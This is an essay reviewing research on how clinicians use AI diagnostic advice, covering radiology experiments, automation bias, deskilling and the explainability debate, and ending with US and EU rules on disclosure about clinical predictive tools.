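*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied how radiologists use good advice. The researchers paid 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients, with and without the software's probability for each finding, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnoses, so the study measured accuracy as agreement with them.

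On the two broad findings in the main analysis, the software was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUROC was 0.85, and the best possible combination of software and radiologist would have reached 0.88. The radiologists took the software's predictions into account, since the gap between their estimates and the software's shrank by 18% when they saw them, but their average performance did not improve. The clinical history, which was not an input to the software, helped them a little.

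The predictions made no difference on average because they helped in some cases and did harm in others. They helped when the software was confident that a finding was absent, and when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the software was unsure, and when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was there.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern by comparing the radiologists with someone who combines two opinions correctly. The calculation uses odds, the chance that a finding is present divided by the chance that it is absent. Written in logarithms, the two opinions simply add up:

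log(odds after advice) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(strength of the software's evidence)

A radiologist who used the evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both their own assessment (*d*) and the software's prediction (*b*). The estimates were 0.88 for *d* and only 0.26 for *b*. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, and the software's prediction is independent evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by nine. The correct new figure is 69%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would arrive at 34%.

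The clinicians gave the software's predictions too little weight, which is called automation neglect. Underweighting alone can't explain why some predictions made their assessments worse, because someone who adjusts an assessment too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. The clinicians also mistakenly treated the software's prediction as independent of their own assessment, although both came from the same X-ray.

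Suppose a finding occurs in 10% of patients and the software puts this patient's chance at 30%. Taken alone, that is evidence for the finding, and a radiologist who has noticed a shadow and thinks the chance is 60% raises that estimate. But the radiologist should probably lower it, because the software would usually have given a higher figure for a real abnormality that visible.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how ignoring this overlap would affect the software's evidence. The error in the table is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the reference diagnosis.

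| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence looks no stronger than it is | 25.1% | −9.5 |
| Evidence looks stronger than it is | 52.4% | +3.2 |
| Evidence points the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 |

The gains and losses, weighted by their shares, almost exactly cancel. Telling radiologists to trust the software more would be a poor remedy, because it would help in the first row of the table but push them further in the wrong direction in the last row.

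Other studies give some support for this under-weighting. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found it in a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study erred in the same direction, adopting only a tenth of the corrections they should have accepted.

Physicians may similarly fail to benefit from a language model's advice. In Goh and colleagues' chatbot experiment, the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but Sánchez points out that the trial tested neither explanation.

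### Why experience failed to predict who gained

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, used data from 140 of the same radiologists to look for those who benefit. Some did better with the software and some did worse, but years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools did not predict which, either separately or combined. The radiologists predicted to gain more on the basis of all three traits gained slightly less than the others, a difference well within chance.

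Yu and colleagues found that radiologists' unaided skill did not reliably predict how much they gained from AI help. A radiologist who happens to read a set of X-rays badly will probably do better on them the next time, with or without help. If researchers use the same X-rays to measure both skill and improvement, weak readers therefore seem to gain the most. The researchers saw a strong association of this kind in their data, but it disappeared when they measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. Some earlier reports that AI helps weaker doctors most may reflect the same error.

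The size of the software's error did matter. The radiologists' error shrank by 0.7 points on average when the software's probability was within 20 points of the reference, but grew by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off. The software was that far off in only 371 readings, compared with about 176,000 in which it was within 20 points.

These results are consistent with the finding that experience protects against wrong advice. An expert who is slow to accept any advice avoids some of the tool's mistakes but also misses some of its corrections, and the two effects can offset each other. Jackson and colleagues' review fits this account: experts followed the advice less often than non-experts in five of ten studies, and there was no clear difference in the other five. Nine studies found similar performance benefits for both groups, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found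 that experts gained more.

How well radiologists know their own limits may be a better predictor of how much they gain from the software. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed data on all 227 radiologists and measured the gap between each one's average confidence and their accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a smaller gap gained more. This makes sense because radiologists need to know when they are likely to be wrong to decide when to defer. But the association was small, with a typical difference in the gap corresponding to about half a percentage point of accuracy, and it was no longer significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration.

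### Five years of lung scans

Experiments last hours or weeks, and reliance may change with longer use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists across 117,063 scans as an American hospital system introduced software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. When the software finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and marks the suspicious area with a heat map.

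In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. The study has no independent record of which patients had clots, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Deaths among patients stayed about the same after the software arrived, which is evidence against a serious decline in care, but the number of deaths is not sensitive enough to detect a modest one.

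Even after years of use, some radiologists rejected half of the clots the software reported, while others rejected almost none. The researchers measured how often radiologists examined alerts by whether they moved the cursor over them. Those who examined a moderate share agreed with the software most often, in 91% of cases. Agreement was 81% both for radiologists who rarely examined alerts and for those who often did. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was bypassing the software and the second was vetting it. If so, a hospital can learn little from an override rate alone about whether its staff are using a tool well.

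Some patients had a second scan within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan against the software's advice, neither radiologist nor software found one on 54% of the second scans. This is weak evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong, since treatment may have cleared the clot before the second scan.

### Anchoring, time pressure and fear of blame

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whichever judgement came first, could produce either error. A clinician who has already settled on a diagnosis may adjust too little when good advice arrives, and one who sees the advice first may stay too close to it even if it is wrong. This effect is not specific to advice from machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice made physicians less accurate by about the same amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or from a human expert.

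Advice can also reassure clinicians without leading them to re-examine the case. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms, saw the software's output, and could then revise their answers. They changed ratings about as often because the software had pointed out something they had missed as because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they did so mainly because they trusted the software.

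Clinicians rely more on AI under time pressure, which can help them. In one study in Jackson and colleagues' review, a time limit made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone. With AI available, they relied on it more and were as accurate as colleagues without a limit. Relying more on a poor tool would presumably make them less accurate. At the hospitals with the clot software, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled over the study, so haste may have contributed to the falling rejection rate.

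There is little evidence that fear of blame affects how clinicians use advice. Agarwal and colleagues tested one way it might affect radiologists, which is that those worried about liability would let the software raise their estimate of a finding's probability but never lower it. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the software gave a finding a very low probability, which doesn't fit that idea. But they risked no lawsuit by misreading old X-rays in an experiment, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of fear in a hospital.

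### Deciding first and showing uncertainty

The simplest remedy is to require clinicians to commit to a judgment before they see the advice, but the results are disappointing. In one version of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 35 radiologists assessed every case alone before assessing it with the software, and the researchers found no evidence that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality. Xu and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of order on accuracy in their skin-disease experiment.

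Showing how certain the software is can help clinicians decide how much weight to give its advice, but it does not always improve their performance. One study in Jackson and colleagues' review found that it improved diagnoses overall, but performance fell when the system reported high certainty, perhaps because clinicians then stopped checking. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists saw a probability for every finding and did worse when that probability was in the middle range. They apparently treated an uncertain prediction as a reason to worry, when they should have relied on their own reading.

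Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had more success with a separate check on the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests, and each recommendation came with a traffic light and a rating averaged from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

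This is the most promising remedy so far, because the traffic light gives physicians a sign that differs between good and bad advice, which most explanations don't. But that single figure doesn't separate better rejection of wrong advice from better use of right advice, and the trial can't show whether the benchmark score or the traffic light caused the improvement. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to catch. Models trained on similar text may make the same real mistakes, and the light would then be green for wrong advice.

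### Training and feedback

General instruction has done little to prevent these errors. The physicians in the first Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course. Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists the software's performance and 50 examples of its output, and required them to answer questions about it correctly before they began. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference either. In Jackson and colleagues' review, the studies that examined clinicians' knowledge of AI found that this knowledge had no effect on their decisions or made them worse.

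Clinicians can't judge when to defer to software if they never learn how their past choices turned out. Feedback would address this by telling a radiologist, for example, that they had rejected the software's advice 40 times last month and been wrong in 30 of those cases. None of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review tried such feedback, so we don't yet know whether it works. It would also be hard to provide in fields such as embryo selection, where embryologists readily change their choices but seldom find out how the rejected embryo would have developed.

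### Giving each case to one party

If clinicians are bad at combining a tool's advice with their own judgment, a hospital could avoid asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to divide chest X-rays among the software alone, the radiologist alone and the radiologist with the software. The software alone would handle the cases it predicts with high confidence. Most of the rest would go to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, and few would go to a radiologist who does.

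The calculation suggests that, for one common finding, the division of cases with the fewest costly errors would involve a radiologist in about half of them. It would be more accurate than having radiologists read every case, and would save $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading costs. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would be worth giving to both the radiologist and the tool, so the argument for dividing cases between them depends on radiologists' mistakes being hard to fix.

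In a 2025 editorial published by the radiology society RSNA, Pranav Rajpurkar, a member of the same team, and the physician Eric Topol argued for separate roles for software and radiologists. Rajpurkar said that radiology is "stuck between distrust and dependence" (RSNA, 2025). Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one of their models, in which software handles clear cases, radiologists handle others, and the two handle the rest together.

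Software has worked alone before, in a trial of 900 people with diabetes that Sánchez describes. It detected eye disease with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, without a specialist checking its results. But that system detects a single disease, while a chest X-ray can show many, and Agarwal and colleagues considered one finding at a time. They also worked out how to divide cases between software and radiologists from past readings, and did not try the division in a clinic. Radiologists might read cases differently if they know the software has passed on only the difficult ones.

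### Colonoscopy after the software is switched off

Radiologists would still practise working without software if the two had separate roles, but they might not if it assisted them constantly. The best-known evidence that skill can suffer under constant assistance is a study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In one randomised trial, software that marks possible growths on the screen raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

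Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the software, 795 in the three months before it arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjustment for other recorded differences.

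The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The patients examined without the software may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the season may have mattered. The confidence interval also matches a calculation that treats all 1,443 examinations as independent. Because only 19 doctors performed them, the true uncertainty may be larger. Even if the fall was real, the doctors may not have lost skill. They may have grown used to the marks and searched less carefully without them, which a reminder might correct. Three months is too short to show whether the effect would last.

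This was the only direct study of clinicians' unaided performance after exposure to AI that Sánchez found in a search in July and August 2026. Trainees may be at greater risk because they could come to depend on a tool before acquiring the skill. But the support for that concern in *Large language models in emergency medicine education*, a 2026 review, comes mainly from opinion pieces and surveys. A hospital could check whether its own doctors are losing skill by switching the software off for a random sample of examinations and tracking what they find.

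## Is it acceptable to use a tool that nobody can explain?

Explanations seldom help clinicians reject a tool's bad advice, but unexplained advice may still be unacceptable, because a patient might be owed reasons even if those reasons don't improve diagnosis. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether medical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

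### Advice and automated decisions

According to Blackman and Veerapen, many arguments for requiring explanations confuse software that advises a clinician with software that decides by itself. A clinician who receives an unexplained score as advice weighs it with everything else known about the patient before deciding. If an opaque program alone refuses someone an intensive-care bed, the patient can't learn why or contest the refusal, but a patient refused by a doctor who considered the program's score can ask the doctor for reasons. Blackman and Veerapen conclude that fundamental rights and fairness rule out opaque software that decides by itself, but that none of the arguments they reviewed rules out opaque advice.

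The distinction is sound, but a product's label doesn't show which practice a hospital has adopted. A clinician who approves every output has in effect automated the decision. Their conclusion may also be too strict about automation. Some researchers propose letting software clear obviously normal chest X-rays alone, which the conclusion would forbid for any opaque software, however accurate. Giving patients the right to have a doctor review the result might protect them as well as a ban would.

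### Drugs that nobody understood

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case against requiring explanations. He argues first that doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. They gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Second, plausible explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because in theory removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until trials showed that the theory was false. Third, a less accurate test leaves more patients undiagnosed or wrongly treated. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, tested accuracy should count for more than explanation.

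One reply, which Blackman and Veerapen quote, is that accuracy alone doesn't make patients healthier, because people respond differently to a machine's output than to their own judgement. The chest X-ray experiment supports this, since the radiologists' average accuracy didn't change when they were given software that outperformed most of them.

But London's conditions for using an opaque tool largely answer that objection. They include comparing the tool with ordinary care in trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients, using it only for the tasks tested, and continuing to check it afterwards. Few of the tools now in hospitals have passed such trials. Someone who accepts London's whole argument can use opaque tools in principle, but would have had to reject Epic's first sepsis model when hospitals began installing it.

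### How far the drug analogy holds

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Epic replaced its sepsis formula with a different type of model and then tuned the new model to each health system. A drug changed that much would have to be tested as a new drug. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for a related problem, in which users may not understand how an update has changed a tool they had learned to work with.

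Even if a hospital never changes a model, the model's alarms can become less reliable when the hospital's mix of patients changes. Suppose a model catches 80% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. If 10% of patients have the disease, 1,000 patients produce 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 47% of alarms are correct. If that share falls to 2%, there are 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14% are correct. A doctor who relied on the alarms as much as before would be making a mistake.

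The benefit of a drug can also vary between groups of patients and over time. A drug that prevents a fifth of deaths saves 20 lives per 1,000 patients when the risk of death is 10%, but only 4 when it is 2%. Antibiotics stop working as bacteria become resistant. The difference in stability between drugs and machine-learning tools is therefore partly one of degree, and repeated local validation of the tools can deal with much of it.

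Poorly understood drugs and opaque models are harder to equate when a doctor must judge whether a result applies to an unusual patient. A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen says that a doctor can withhold lithium from a patient unlike those in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare a patient with a model's training data in the same way. But that requires the maker to publish a description of the data and the doctor to know which differences matter. Doctors usually know to worry about failing kidneys even when a drug is poorly understood, but they may not know to check the brand of scanner, which might matter for an image reader. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) treats opacity as a problem insofar as it stops people from knowing where a model will work or from combining its output with their own judgement.

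Monitoring can also fail to catch a model's errors. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that has correctly learned that cancers are more often severe in one postal district, where a factory pollutes the air. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm still rates tumours there as more dangerous than they are. Surgeons remove some that would never have done harm, and nobody can tell afterwards that the operations were needless. Véliz and colleagues say only a randomised trial would reveal the error. With an interpretable model, someone who knew about the factory might notice the postal district in the formula and remove that variable sooner. Interpretability is therefore most valuable when nobody learns the outcomes that would expose an error.

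### Belief in a reliable process

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer computational reliabilism as a general theory of when a doctor may believe an opaque tool. They argue that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that gives correct results most of the time, and that people can establish this without following the process step by step. Developers can compare outputs with known answers and check that results don't depend on a quirk of the model. Past successes and failures also count as evidence, as does expert judgement. A doctor can therefore be justified in believing the chemotherapy dose that an opaque program recommends.

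They also argue that explanations can't replace this kind of evidence, because a heat map comes from a second algorithm that the doctor also needs a reason to believe. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations, but it doesn't apply to interpretable models. A nurse who adds up a short points score by hand can see how the total arose without a second algorithm.

Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a justified belief is enough to justify treatment. Suppose a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could say they were putting safety first, and the prediction can't be used to determine which is right.

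Durán and Jongsma's account of transparency is less clear. Their paper says computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency but elsewhere calls transparency necessary for establishing reliability, as Véliz and colleagues noticed. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma answer that nobody has to examine the algorithm's inner workings, yet they also expect physicians to be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. Reliability alone doesn't help physicians do this, because a tool's average accuracy doesn't show which of its outputs are wrong.

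### Explanations that reassure falsely

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanations can't fill that gap and instead give false assurance. Their argument depends on two premises: today's explanations don't reliably show whether an output is right, and people trust a tool more when it comes with an explanation. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Marzyeh Ghassemi's research suggests that people see explainable AI as more trustworthy even when it is less accurate. In the University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes*, she says that people trust AI too much when they think it can do something they can't, or when they expect it to reduce a risk. Both are common in emergency and intensive care. A rule requiring explanations could therefore make care worse.

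Boris Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science* the same year. They said that a post hoc explanation gives its reader "ersatz understanding", a term quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

Tests of heat maps support the first premise well, because the maps looked about as plausible for false findings as for true ones. The evidence for the second premise is stronger for lay people than for doctors. In the skin-disease experiment, written reasons clearly made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice, but the results for physicians were too uncertain to show harm. The argument is a good reason not to require post hoc explanations. It is a weaker objection to interpretable models, although people can also believe something false because a readable model's pattern sounds medically sensible.

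### High stakes and simpler models

Cynthia Rudin agrees that post hoc explanations can mislead, and concludes that medicine should use models that people can understand without them. She argues that mistakes in medicine do serious harm, that people can find mistakes more easily in a readable model, and that such a model can usually be built with about the same accuracy. If so, a hospital that chooses an opaque model takes on extra risk for little or no gain in accuracy.

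Blackman and Veerapen reply that readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can at most equal the best model overall. That is true, but it doesn't refute Rudin, whose argument only requires the loss of accuracy to be small. Also, nobody can identify the best possible model from a limited set of records. Developers choose among the models they have built, and the best of those may be readable.

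Rudin's conclusion therefore depends on comparing how opaque and readable models perform on each task. *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (Afnan, Rudin and colleagues, 2021) proposes that regulators require this comparison. Regulators would either bar makers from producing an opaque model if a readable one performed similarly, or require them to test the opaque model alongside the best readable alternative. This seems a fair way to divide the burden of proof. It would cost makers money, but they are better placed than a hospital to build both models.

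### An error in one patient

A doctor may also need to know why a tool gave its result to catch a mistake about one patient. Suppose a sepsis score is high mainly because a patient's heart is racing, and the doctor knows that the patient has just had a panic attack. The doctor can discount the score with confidence only if they know that heart rate raised it. Even an accurate tool is wrong about some patients, and the doctor often has information that the tool lacks. Without an explanation, the doctor can't tell whether that information should change the conclusion. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) similarly argues that even rigorous clinical validation can't by itself prevent people from losing control of a tool.

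The best argument for accepting a tool that nobody can explain is that explanations haven't helped doctors reject bad advice in most experiments, although they should. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors already depart from clinical guidelines when a patient's situation calls for it, even though about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. This comparison is a weaker argument, because doctors can usually tell from a guideline which patients it covers, and so can see why it might not fit.

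London argues that even the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk correctly predicted who would die under the care hospitals were already giving. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who could safely go without that care. On this view, hospitals need to know exactly what a model predicts, and they can know that without seeing inside it. But people found the problem by reading a model, and a hospital that knew only the prediction target might not have thought of asthma.

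Doctors may be able to catch errors without an explanation of how the model works. *From principles to practice*, a paper on governing clinical AI, recommends that language-model tools link their statements to identifiable sources and times in the record where possible. A doctor can then check whether the patient had a test result mentioned in the summary. This meets much of the need behind this argument, because doctors usually want to know about the patient rather than how the model works.

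### What patients can claim

Patients may be owed reasons because they are entitled to choose treatment by their own values, and a recommendation can reflect someone else's. Véliz and colleagues describe a patient and a clinician who can't tell whether an opaque algorithm that recommends a course of chemotherapy puts a longer life ahead of avoiding pain. The argument is that a patient who can't find this out can't properly consent.

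Opponents reply that informed consent has never required patients to know how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits. Blackman and Veerapen cite an estimate that up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. These patients can still consent to treatment for those symptoms. Durán and Jongsma blame the lack of choice rather than opacity. They suggest that a tool list several suitable treatments, with their risks and side effects, for the doctor and patient to discuss.

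The unexplained symptom is a poor comparison, because a doctor who can't explain a symptom isn't hiding a preference about how the patient should live. But for the patient in the chemotherapy case, knowing that the developers trained the model to maximise survival and gave no weight to pain would be more useful than a list of influential inputs. Developers can disclose this even when the model is completely opaque, whereas a chart of Shapley values might not show it. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, also argue that current concepts of explainability don't accommodate patients' interests.

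Philosophers often distinguish trusting people from relying on things, because a person who accepts someone's trust takes on obligations. Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, argues that AI can be reliable but can't be trusted in this sense, so greater dependence on it could damage the trust between patients and clinicians. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that not every philosophical account of trust excludes machines.

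Even if Hatherley is right, explanations wouldn't solve the problem. A points score that anyone can read has no more obligations to a patient than a neural network does. Hatherley's argument supports keeping a clinician who answers to the patient for the decision, whatever type of model they consult. Hatherley does defend interpretability in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022), which rejects the charge that preferring it to accuracy is a "lethal prejudice".

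### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection is a hard test for all these positions, because clinics seldom learn what a rejected embryo would have become, and because the choice decides who is born. Afnan and colleagues object to opaque ranking software on several grounds and recommend interpretable models. Their most important demand is for randomised trials of both kinds of model. When they wrote, nobody had published one. The largest trial since then failed to show that software was as good as embryologists, and no explanation of the software's scores could have supplied this evidence. Aufieri and Mastrocola (2025), in *Balancing Technology, Ethics, and Society*, concluded partly from that result that clinical use was not yet justified.

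One objection from Afnan and colleagues is that a model could favour one sex without anyone intending it. Some studies report that male and female embryos develop differently in their first days, so a model that favours a certain pattern of development might select more boys or more girls. Afnan and colleagues expect users of an interpretable model to notice this earlier. That would help, but users who can see that a model favours fast division would still have to know that division speed is linked to sex.

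A direct check is possible with either type of model. Chromosome tests reveal an embryo's sex, so a maker could run its software on stored images of tested embryos and count the males among those it ranks first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 54%, using the usual 5% significance level, it would need roughly

2.8² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.04² ≈ 1,225 top-ranked embryos

A large company can do that before it sells anything. But such a check finds only the biases that people think to look for, and they might notice others if they could read the model.

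Afnan and colleagues also worry about confounders, such as when a model merely detects the mother's age from the image. Suppose 50 of 100 embryos from younger patients lead to pregnancy, compared with 20 of 100 from older patients. A model that scores embryos by the mother's age alone would have an AUROC of about 0.66 across all 200, but it would be useless for choosing between embryos from the same patient.

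An interpretable model could expose this immediately. The usual test, which measures how well the model ranks each patient's own embryos, could also expose it, but is hard to carry out because few patients have several transferred embryos with different outcomes. That difficulty is one of the better arguments for interpretability in IVF. Interpretability could also help with sudden faults. If a change of camera setting made the software misjudge an embryo's shape, an embryologist who could see the shape it had recorded might catch the error the same day.

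Some possible harms would take decades to appear. Afnan and colleagues imagine that the embryo most likely to implant also has a higher risk of cancer in adulthood. The person born from it could hardly claim that the choice harmed them, since a different choice would have produced someone else (the non-identity problem). Parents and society could still object, but they would need long-term studies of the children to discover the pattern, because an interpretable model can't show a risk that nobody has measured.

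Their fear of "machine paternalism", in which software replaces the judgement of clinicians and patients, looks overstated as a prediction. They expected clinicians to find opaque recommendations hard to challenge, and thought it was not yet possible to run a trial combining such recommendations with human judgement. The Embryo Predict trial did combine the two, and embryologists passed over the top-scoring embryo in 19% of cases. A readable model would make it easier to work out what went wrong after an error, but someone would still have to decide whether the clinic or the maker is responsible.

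The patient's part in the decision depends mostly on what the clinic tells them. Afnan and colleagues say that a patient doesn't need to know how cell division or symmetry affected a score, but does need to know the risks, the benefits and how certain those are. Julian Koplin and colleagues argue in Monash University's *Ethical worries when using AI to choose embryos in assisted reproduction* that clinics should tell patients when they use AI and ideally let them opt out, because some patients may have moral objections to letting it help decide which children they have. An opt-out would add little work for a clinic, since choosing an embryo by eye takes only a few minutes.

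## What must makers and hospitals disclose about a tool?

American hospitals will soon be entitled to less information about many of their tools. A federal rule requires makers of patient-record software to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, will require detailed instructions for most medical AI from August 2028, a year later than first planned. Neither the federal rule nor the AI Act gives patients a general right to be told that software contributed to their diagnosis.

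### The American exemption for advice a clinician can check

In the United States, software intended for diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, which the FDA regulates. Congress exempted some decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, introduces the four conditions for the exemption:

- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
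- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

The first condition excludes tools that read medical images, however well they explain their output. For most other tools, the fourth condition matters most. It is the closest American device law comes to requiring an explanation, and it works as an incentive because a maker that lets clinicians check the advice can avoid device regulation altogether.

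The FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly in its September 2022 guidance. Software could qualify if it offered a clinician several options, but not if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment. The FDA also excluded time-critical advice, such as sepsis alerts, because a clinician in a hurry is more likely to accept it unchecked. It recommended that makers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language how the algorithm works, what data they developed it on and how it performed in clinical testing. It also recommended that the software show which of the patient's data it had used and which were missing.

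Senator Bill Cassidy objected in April 2024 that this guidance departed unacceptably from the Act, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. The statute doesn't mention time pressure or the number of options. But the FDA's inference about urgent alerts seems fair, since a nurse who has only a minute can't independently review much.

On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its guidance with a new version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The main relaxation is that the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules merely because software offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. Lawyers call this enforcement discretion, and Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* stresses that the guidance is non-binding.

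Commentators disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance changed. Medmarc says it significantly relaxes the rules, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says it keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift. Covington's view is more accurate for hospital alerts, because time-critical advice still falls outside the exemption. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA didn't ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. They also note that the guidance never specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

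Most of the disclosures the FDA recommends describe the tool as a whole. Only the display of the patient's own data helps a clinician judge a particular piece of advice. The statute requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for that advice, but a maker could follow most of the FDA's recommendations without making this possible.

### Labels on cleared devices

A device that needs FDA clearance must come with labelling. For equipment that only professionals may use, this covers its purpose, directions for use, hazards and precautions. These general rules don't require a maker to describe its training data or report accuracy separately for men and women. The FDA can demand more for a particular type of device. In January 2025 it also published non-binding draft guidance recommending that makers of AI devices describe their data and their performance by patient group, perhaps in a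 short standard document called a model card. The FDA publishes a summary of most clearances, but some contain far less about testing than the one for Embryo Predict.

### Thirty-one facts about a predictive tool

Many prediction tools reach clinicians through patient-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies this software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to the National Law Review.

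ONC's HTI-1 rule (2024) made disclosure about predictive tools a condition of certification from the start of 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) quotes the rule's definition of a predictive tool, which covers any technology that derives relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output. This includes logistic regression as well as neural networks. Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI* gives sepsis prediction as an example and says language models will probably count too when a health-record company supplies them for clinical decisions.

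The 31 facts include who built and paid for the tool, what it is for, where it should not be used, what data it was trained on, and how well it performs. They also cover fairness between groups of patients and plans for monitoring and updates. Makers must give these facts in plain language, but HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that a link out of the record is enough. The Duke team's one-page sheet for Sepsis Watch, written years before any rule required one, contained much of the same information.

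Crowell & Moring explain that HTI-1 does not require a health-record company to supply the 31 facts about another company's tool that a hospital chooses to add, even if the tool's output appears in the record. Makers can also mark the results of outside testing as unavailable, so a company can comply even if no one independent has tested its model. And because none of the facts concerns an individual patient, a tool can meet every requirement and remain completely opaque.

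### The repeal

In December 2025 the agency, then known as ASTP/ONC, proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the requirement, and it finalised the removal in October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's auditors, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026. Until then the 31 facts remain compulsory. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that health-record companies will also no longer have to manage the risks of predictive tools or keep that work up to date.

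ASTP/ONC (2025) doubted that anyone read the facts, and it gave several other reasons for the change. One was a complaint from health-record companies that they faced strict requirements while other technology firms selling similar tools faced none. This unequal treatment was a flaw in HTI-1, but the agency lacks the authority to fix it by extending the requirements to everyone.

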